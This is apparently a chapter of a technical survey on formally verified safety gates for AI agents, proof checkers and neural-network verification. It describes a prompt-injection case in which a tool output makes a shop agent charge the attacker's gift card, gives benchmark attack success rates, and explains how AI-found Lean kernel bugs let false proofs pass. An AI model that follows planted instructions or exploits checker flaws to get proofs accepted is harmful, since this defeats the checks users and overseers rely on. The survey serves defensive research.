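Checking this condition takes detailed knowledge. Schneider points out that the rule against sending messages after reading a file works as intended only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Someone has to find all of these ways, including any that are deep in the system.

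*Containment Verification* calls the condition "effect exclusivity" and says that designers can strengthen the guarantee by offering fewer types of action in the agent's interface. If one of the actions is "run any command", a proof about the interface guarantees almost nothing, because that single action can have almost any effect. The paper recommends combining a verified gate with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong beneath the gate.

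### Proving the gate's code

The payment proof covered a written rule, but in practice a gate is code inside an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. *Containment Verification* applies the same reasoning to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. The Dafny code represents the model as a procedure with no body that can return any value of the type `Action`. Dafny therefore has to prove that the policy holds for every action the interface can express, including actions no existing model would choose.

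The proof connects two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one, $M$, is a simple machine with the policy built in, and the detailed one, $I$, follows how the framework operates. The proof first establishes that $M$ obeys the policy whatever actions it receives. It then establishes three links between the two:

1. The starting states of $M$ and $I$ match.
2. Whenever $I$ takes a step in response to an action, $M$ can take a matching step in response to the same action, and the resulting states match again.
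3. If the step of $M$ obeys the policy, so does the matching step of $I$.

The theorem follows by induction. For any run of $I$, the first two links produce a run of $M$ that responds to the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies the policy, so by the third link every step of $I$ does too. A refused action counts as a step with no external effect.

Under PocketFlow's policy, the agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The interface offers four types of action.

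AI models wrote the specification and the proof in a seven-stage pipeline built on two versions of Claude. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does, so the model that wrote the safety rules had no access to the code. Before the final proof, the pipeline also checked that the specification was well formed and that Dafny rejected two deliberately broken versions of the proof, one without its invariant and one with a modelling mistake.

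The evaluation used four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the agent's program. When the researchers compiled the verified code to Python and tested it on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

One of the accepted proofs nevertheless protected nothing. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had no field for documents, only one for tool calls. A model without access to the code recorded document reads as tool calls, so the rule "every recorded call is on the approved list" applied to them. In a comparison run, the model could see the code. It noticed that document reads were not tool calls and left the field empty. The rule then became

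$$\forall t \in \varnothing:\; t \in \text{approved} ,$$

which is true whatever documents the agent reads. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. It passed all the pipeline's checks as well as Dafny's. The paper suggests an additional check that each rule applies to at least one action that can occur.

The theorem also does not cover concurrency (several processes running at once), timing, hardware faults or side channels (indirect leaks of information, for example through variations in running time). It applies to the framework's operational model, and no proof connects that model to the running system at those levels. The theorem also does not cover the content of what the agent writes, so a lie or a manipulative message can satisfy the policy. Four action types is a small number, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for large frameworks with dozens.

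### Formal policies for working agents

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate for richer policies and measured its effect on agents. Their system, LeanGuard, uses policies written in Lean. A permit authorises a type of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. For a proposed call together with the known facts and the history so far, $c$, the gate decides by the formula

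$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{no errors in } c .$$

The gate allows an action only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and the gate was able to evaluate all of them. The last condition stops missing data from counting as permission. Without it, a rule against refunding cancelled orders might fail to block a refund just because the order's status was missing.

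Rules can also cover past events, for example by requiring that the agent has looked up an order before changing it, or that it changes each order at most once. The facts come from the company's database and the gate's own log, never from text the agent has read. In Sankar and colleagues' example, an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's output to make a shop's agent charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. Rules like these would also stop some of the frauds that the payment gate lets through.

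Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the gate allows a call exactly when the call satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

They then tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, τ²-bench and DTap. In τ²-bench, the agents handle customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The team wrote 45 rules for these three businesses in 583 lines of Lean. DTap measures whether attackers can make agents misbehave by instructing them directly or by planting instructions in what they read. The table compares agents without a gate to agents that had LeanGuard and also received an explanation of each refusal.

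| | No gate | LeanGuard with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran and changed something | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: conversations in which an AI judge found a violation | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: planted instructions that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

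The zero is good evidence that the implementation works, but it only measures compliance with LeanGuard's own rules. The AI judge checked the agents against the original written policy and still found violations in 6.5% of conversations. Some of these were the judge's mistakes. In 18 cases, for instance, it flagged an agent for switching on roaming, which the gate had correctly allowed because the customer's phone was abroad. Others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy, or confirmations that the customer had not properly given. A separate model simulated the confirmation screen in the experiment, and the proof does not cover how a conversation is turned into a record of consent. The judge was also one of the models under test, so its figures are only approximate.

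On τ²-bench, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the safety checks and 70.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agents received refusals without an explanation, they completed 68.9%, a significant drop, and often tried the same call again.

The 12.5% on DTap came about because Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change anything, so most harmless tasks that required a change failed along with the attacks. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where harmless tasks rarely need changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The low attack rates elsewhere therefore exaggerate how well the gate would protect a company that needs its agents to do more than read.

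A gate on tool calls cannot prevent most of the remaining harm. In the customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of cases, compared with 41.0% without the gate. In the medical tests, five types of direct attack, including ones that altered a diagnosis or ignored an allergy, still had success rates between 21.4% and 37.0%.

LeanGuard can also look for a permitted alternative to a refused call, much as an editing monitor does. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. For 88 of them, Lean found an alternative and proved that the policy allowed it, usually in about two milliseconds. The agents never received these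 suggestions, so their effect on real tasks is unknown.

### False alarms and checks on text

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an instruction hidden in an email or a web page can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that each look normal. To catch such attacks, a monitor needs rules about the whole sequence, including where each piece of data came from, but existing benchmarks do not always record this origin.

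General rules about sequences of actions can raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test on recorded runs in which such rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on an agent in the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If one run in a hundred were an attack, a monitor using these rules on 10,000 runs would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. If it blocked every run it flagged, it would stop more than a quarter of legitimate work and still miss three attacks in ten. These errors can occur even when the monitor applies its rules perfectly, because the rules describe harm only roughly.

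Text is harder to check because a program must first work out what it means. *PL-Guard* (2026) separates interpreting the text from applying the rules. A language model estimates the probability that certain facts hold of a request and its answer, for example that the request seeks harmful instructions. A logic program then combines these probabilities according to explicit rules. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, the model complied with 22.0% of the unsafe requests when unprotected, 6.0% when a language model judged the answers without the logic program, and 0.5% with PL-Guard. But PL-Guard also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the language-model judge.

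The rules make each decision easier to inspect, since people can see which facts and rules led to a refusal. But they do not prove that the answer is safe, because if the language model misinterprets a request, the logic program applies its rules correctly to a false premise.

### Errors from translating policies into logic

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal rules. The proofs cannot detect mistakes in this step. An AI tool drafted LeanGuard's rules and people corrected them, yet two of the 45 rules are stricter than the policies they came from. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 164 broke only those two rules.

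Leaving the whole translation to a language model is riskier. *NOMOS* (2026) compiled written policies into gates automatically and found that the rules a language model extracts are not safe to enforce as they stand. The structural defects fell into a few recurring types, and simple checks against the tools' definitions could detect every type that appeared on τ²-bench without a theorem prover or a second model. But one behavioral defect showed up only when the researchers compared the rules with records of real conversations.

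Repeating the translation can reveal where the original text is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements for medical devices into logic several times, independently, then uses a solver to test whether the versions agree. If they disagree, the requirement may be ambiguous, and a person can decide what it should mean before anyone enforces it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every version may contain the same mistake.

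*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing a policy on scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and introducing deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. People also need help reading formal policies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in plain terms which requests a cloud access policy allows, and checks that description against the policy mathematically. In a user study where participants reviewed policy changes, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

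## AI-written programs that come with a proof, and errors in the checker

When an agent writes a program, a gate can check the program's actions one at a time. The user can also require a proof about the whole program and check it once, before running it. Verifying AI output works best in this case, because a program is a fixed text whose behaviour is mathematically defined, and a failed check stops the program before it runs.

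### Proof-carrying code

George Necula described this arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) for computers that have to run code they can't trust, such as an operating system extension written by a stranger. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that the program never reads memory outside a given region. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer runs a small checker on the proof and, if the proof is valid, runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

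Suppose a producer sends a loop that adds up the first $n$ entries of a list $a$ with $\ell$ entries, where $n \le \ell$. The loop starts with $i = 0$. As long as $i < n$, it adds $a[i]$ to the total and raises $i$ by 1. The policy requires $0 \le i < \ell$ whenever the program reads $a[i]$. The producer attaches an invariant, $0 \le i$, and the user's computer works out from the program and the invariant what needs proof:

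1. The invariant holds at the start: $0 \le 0$.
2. Every read obeys the policy: $(0 \le i) \wedge (i < n) \wedge (n \le \ell) \Rightarrow 0 \le i < \ell$.
3. Each round preserves the invariant: $(0 \le i) \wedge (i < n) \Rightarrow 0 \le i + 1$.

All three are easy to prove. If the producer had mistakenly written $i \le n$ in the loop, the second statement would have to hold for $i = n = \ell$, where it is false. No proof would exist, so the user's computer would reject the program.

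The user's computer derives these statements from the code it received, so the producer can't substitute easier ones. For the same reason, the user needs no signature to guard against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Finding invariants and proofs can take people months, while checking them is mechanical. The check works the same way whoever wrote the program, so a user can accept programs from a model that nobody understands. A better model finds acceptable candidates sooner, but Kang and Kim prove that it does not change which questions the checker can settle. The user must still trust the checker, the software that derives the statements to be proved, and the hardware. A loop that added every entry twice would also satisfy this policy.

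### From twenty person-years to 102 days

For a long time, the producer's half of the work took more labor than most producers could manage. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls memory and hardware for all other programs. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that 8,700 lines of C are correct against a specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

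*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a comparable project in which AI agents wrote the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. That is at most about seven person-months, assuming both worked on it full time. The comparison with seL4 is rough because the kernels and theorems differ, but the xv6 theorem is no easier. It covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment. It also applies to the compiled machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

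Kaashoek and Zeldovich still did much of the thinking. They laid out the overall plan, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers, and wrote prompts that added up to about three times the length of their paper. The agents' proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof, so people have to read the theorem but not the proof itself.

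Part of the theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system prints only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print.

The proof also means that no user program, verified or not, can corrupt the kernel's memory, so a harmful program can't take over the machine that way. But it does not rule out one process leaking data to another, which may be all an AI agent needs to steal secrets.

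The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the formal description of RISC-V processors. The whole proof depends on this description, which is part of the trusted base and comes from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard.

### How often models succeed, and who writes the specification

Success rates depend heavily on how much the model has to write. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, the model receives the specification and code and fills in missing proof hints. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68% of the programs when the benchmark came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best model in a later test, and about 96% for all the tested models combined.

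Rates were lower when the model received only a specification and had to write both the code and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) presents the largest benchmark of this kind, with more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The pass rate for Lean was 27% at release in September 2025. On one group of 4,006 Lean tasks, GPT-5 solved 38.0%, and all nine models together solved only 41.8%.

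*VeriContest* (2026) starts from a description in ordinary language, so the model has to write the specification as well as the code and proof. The benchmark has 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The strongest of ten models wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, a correct specification for 57.16% and a proof for 13.82%. It produced all three together for 6.76%.

Other tests give higher figures. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas of an existing Rocq proof about small Turing machines. The model proved 258 of them with no human input beyond the prompt, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. But people had already divided the problem into lemmas, which is much of the work. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 24 practical tasks in Lean, Dafny and DRAT,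 a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 16 over three runs.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and in the xv6 project agents got much further with expert guidance and three months of work. Low success rates are also a smaller problem for safety than they seem to be. If the model finds no proof, the user does not run the program, so the user goes without a program but is not exposed to a harmful one.

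A wrong specification is worse, because the checker accepts the result. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program and specifies only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the proof is valid. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same entries as the input. On VeriContest, even the strongest model failed to write a correct specification for more than four problems in ten, even though contest problems are short and clearly worded.

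For this reason, many projects keep the specification in human hands. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, runs a project called Hex in which people write specifications for algebra software and agents write both the code and the proofs. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and had AI provers show that it matched definitions from existing specification libraries. Kaashoek and Zeldovich let agents help with intermediate specifications, where a mistake does little harm because Rocq checks that they fit together to prove the final theorem. *Containment Verification* went further and let models write the safety rules themselves, but one of its accepted proofs provided no protection.

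Mathematicians face the same difficulty when a model translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the model can change the meaning to get a version that Lean accepts. They show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the statement written in Lean, but it does not verify the written argument. Someone who reads an English description of a program and trusts the label "verified" also depends on a translation.

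### When the checker is wrong

Klaus and colleagues write that because the Lean kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". This holds only if the kernel is sound. Proof assistants have a statement called False, which should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. If a kernel accepts a proof of False, an AI can extend that proof into an accepted proof that any program meets any specification.

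In March 2026 Stérin reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. In July Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in that kernel that could make it accept a proof of anything. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) play down the danger because a malicious program can exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

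Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has settled the question, but Lean accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

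In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the error to the way the kernel handled certain data types. A type can refer to itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary definition for such types, and in doing so it dropped some of their arguments without checking them. Nanoda did check those arguments, but the old version had an unrelated gap, which Bailey's project had closed a week before the Lean bug was reported. The false proof used an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

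Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several other mistakes. Lean's recommended defence against dishonest proofs is comparator, a tool that keeps the check separate from the program that built the proof. The notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, list two soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, that affected even comparator's users unless they also ran an external checker. Eleven days later, the notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) described three more ways to prove False.

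| Fixed | What went wrong | Did nanoda accept a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The kernel left some arguments in nested data types unchecked | Yes, an old version did, because of its own bug |
| 21 August | The kernel stored the results of equality tests in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the tests | No |
| 21 August | A test for whether something is a proposition answered "no" when it should have rejected the input | Yes |
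| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | No |

The runtime is the software that manages memory and provides other basic services for every compiled Lean program. The kernel is one of these programs, so a fault in the runtime can undermine the kernel even if the kernel's logic is correct. The same patch replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in that version could also lead to unsound results.

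A proof checker can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no fault. Lean can evaluate an expression either from its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. For one text-handling function, the two methods gave different results on extreme inputs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it used this mismatch to write a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and the list for this one showed that it relied on compiled code, but a user who checked only the tick marks in the editor would have missed this.

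According to the notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three August bugs matter when someone checks proofs from an untrusted source, because triggering any of them takes a deliberately constructed input. People who write their own proofs are very unlikely to trigger one by accident. AI models are also an untrusted source, even when nobody intends to cheat, because a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof could find one that passes only because of a bug.

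### Small kernels, second checkers and quick repairs

One response to kernel bugs is to put less in the kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean and Rocq build complicated features into their kernels that other systems derive from a few axioms. Proof assistants such as HOL Light construct recursive data types outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction. The Collatz bug fits this criticism, since it was in the kernel's support for these types.

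Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers. To run one, a proof assistant has to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. At the end of July, Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes found by Selsam's search, and in August nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality tests. Experts found these bugs by looking for them, not in false proofs submitted as genuine, but the results show that a second checker can catch errors the first misses.

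In proof-carrying code, stored proofs also let the user check a proof without running the producer's software, a use Paulson does not discuss. De Moura makes a related point against the suggestion that Lean should restrict the programs that build proofs. An attacker can bypass any such restriction by writing the proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process.

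The benefit of a second checker depends on who produces the proofs. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand and their errors were unrelated, only one bad proof in a million would pass both. That calculation does not apply to a producer who looks for proofs that, like the Collatz disproof, pass both. Checkers can also share errors. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types was copied from the kernel.

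The most thorough way to guard against errors in the checker is to verify it. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels (proof checkers) and a command that runs all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO.

The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which it is true. False has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This assumes that set theory is consistent. A proof of this kind always needs some assumption, because no sufficiently strong consistent theory can prove its own consistency. It also assumes that the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, did not let an error through. Con-leche is also fast enough to check Lean's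 main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

The proof covers con-leche's code but not Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn that code into a working program and may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. If a compiler bug made con-leche accept a false proof, con-ron would accept it too only if Rust's compiler or runtime had a matching bug, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

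De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments as large as some recent ones. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another recent project has more than 50 million.

Lean's developers also repair bugs quickly. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urge people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. In mathematics, a quick repair undoes most of the damage, since anyone can recheck old proofs with the new kernel and withdraw the false ones. But a user who has already run a program relying on a false proof can't undo what it did, so it makes sense to run several checkers beforehand when the stakes are high.

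### What was proved about lean-zip, and what was not

Even with a perfect checker, a proof covers only part of the software that runs. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems states that for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d .$$

Other proofs cover the steps of the compression method. The equation applies only to data that lean-zip compressed. A file from a stranger may be damaged or malicious.

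*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. The experimenter gave Claude the code without the theorems or documentation, so that Claude would not learn the program was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million runs. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known weaknesses in zlib.

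Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. This is not due to the theorems alone, because Lean's type system prevents many such errors in any Lean program. The result is still notable because zlib has had similar errors for decades.

The search found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. An archive includes a field for the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. An archive with an impossibly large number in that field therefore made the program run out of memory and stop. The crash doesn't contradict any theorem, because the agents hadn't proved anything about this part of the program.

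The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To reserve memory for a list of bytes, the runtime added a small amount to the requested size. For a very large request, the sum was too large for the computer's number format and wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved far too little memory and the program could write past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and any Lean program that let an attacker influence the size of such a request.

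The two bugs call for different remedies. The agents could prevent the crash by specifying how the archive reader should handle bad input and proving that it does so. More proofs about lean-zip's own code would not have prevented the memory error, because they all assume that the runtime works. Removing that assumption requires a proof about the runtime itself, or one about the finished machine code, like the one Kaashoek and Zeldovich provided for xv6.

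Researchers saw a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a verified C compiler. They found bugs in the unverified part that reads the program, but none in the verified optimisation steps. Until someone verifies the rest of lean-zip and the software beneath it, a user who opens strangers' archives with it should run it in a sandbox.

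## Proving properties of trained networks

A proof about a program like lean-zip can follow the structure of its loops and functions. A trained network has little such structure. It is one long formula of additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, with thousands or millions of constants set by training, so a proof about it has to deal with the arithmetic directly.

The statement to prove is usually short. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the verifier has to show that

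$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y .$$

For a robustness certificate, $X$ contains every image whose colour values each differ from those of a given image by at most $\varepsilon$, and $Y$ contains every output that assigns the original label.

$X$ can also describe a whole range of situations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. The system must therefore advise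 a turn, but the property does not require the turn to be in a safe direction.

### Why exact verification is hard

The difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions. The most common one in this field is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU is active if it passes its input on unchanged and inactive if it outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a violation or show that there is none for that pattern. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ patterns, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network.

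Katz and colleagues argued that no method can avoid this explosion in every case, unless a great many other hard problems also have fast solutions. In technical terms, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in $X$ leads to a forbidden output. Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is something like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $c$" becomes $1-c$, and the clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes

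$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c) ,$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output adds up all the clauses, so it can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that always settled this question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so nothing yet stops $a$ from being 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a component to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it let intermediate values through. Their replacement computes

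$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 ,$$

which is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that every violation has a short description that is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself, without showing that its digits stay within any limit. Sälzer and Lange used the pattern of active ReLUs instead, since linear programming can do the rest. They showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one layer and a single output.

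This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Katz and colleagues developed a method called Reluplex, whose key idea, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is to delay splitting into cases. Reluplex lets some ReLU equations fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and tries both states of a ReLU only if repairs keep failing. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden nodes, whereas Reluplex proved several properties of the 300-ReLU networks.

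Verification becomes even harder if the weights are known only to within some tolerance, for example because the hardware stores them imprecisely. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves this even for networks with no ReLUs, which can be verified with a linear program when the weights are known exactly. With uncertain weights, however tight the tolerance, verifying these networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

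### Interval bounds, linear bounds and splitting

Most tools compute a bound that the output is certain to stay within, rather than trying to find the worst output exactly. If every value within the bound is acceptable, the property holds.

Take a tiny network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) .$$

The claim is that $y \le 3$. In fact $y$ never exceeds 2. If both ReLUs are active, $y = 2x_1$, and if only one is active, $y$ is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$.

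Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each quantity in the network, layer by layer. The sum and the difference both lie between $-2$ and $2$, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent. They can't both reach 2, since the first does so only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$.

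Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part separately. Here the verifier can split on the sign of $x_2$:

| Part | Range of $x_1+x_2$ | Range of $x_1-x_2$ | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 \le x_2 \le 1$ | $-1$ to $2$ | $-2$ to $1$ | $2 + 1 = 3$ |
| $-1 \le x_2 \le 0$ | $-2$ to $1$ | $-1$ to $2$ | $1 + 2 = 3$ |

The two parts cover every input, so the claim is true. Proving a tighter bound takes more splits. If the verifier cuts the range of $x_2$ into pieces of width $w$, the interval bound is $2 + w$. Proving $y \le 2.5$ therefore takes four pieces, and no finite number of pieces will prove $y \le 2$.

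Linear bound propagation keeps more information. It bounds each quantity by a linear formula in the inputs. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} .$$

In the example, $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le z/2 + 1$. Adding the bounds for both ReLUs gives

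$$y \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3 .$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which proves the claim without any split. The verifier can use any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as a lower bound. CROWN picks these lines by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN optimizes their slopes to tighten the final bound.

A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU. With two ReLUs there are four cases, in which $y$ equals 0, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ or $2x_1$. None of these exceeds 2, so this split proves the exact maximum. A verifier that keeps splitting until every ReLU has a fixed state will eventually settle any question about a ReLU network, but it may have to check all $2^n$ cases. Tools therefore spend much of their effort choosing splits that tighten the bounds quickly. Many also start with a quick search for a counterexample, since a single violating input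 disproves the property.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, add another difficulty. An attention layer turns scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, one for each token, into weights $e^{s_j} / \sum_r e^{s_r}$. Every weight depends on every score, so bounding the weights one at a time gives loose results. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the exact minimum of a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j e^{s_j} / \sum_r e^{s_r}$ when each score can vary within its own interval. The paper proves that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. If the verifier sorts the tokens by increasing $c_j$, the scores at their high ends come first and those at their low ends follow, so it has to try only $K+1$ combinations instead of $2^K$.

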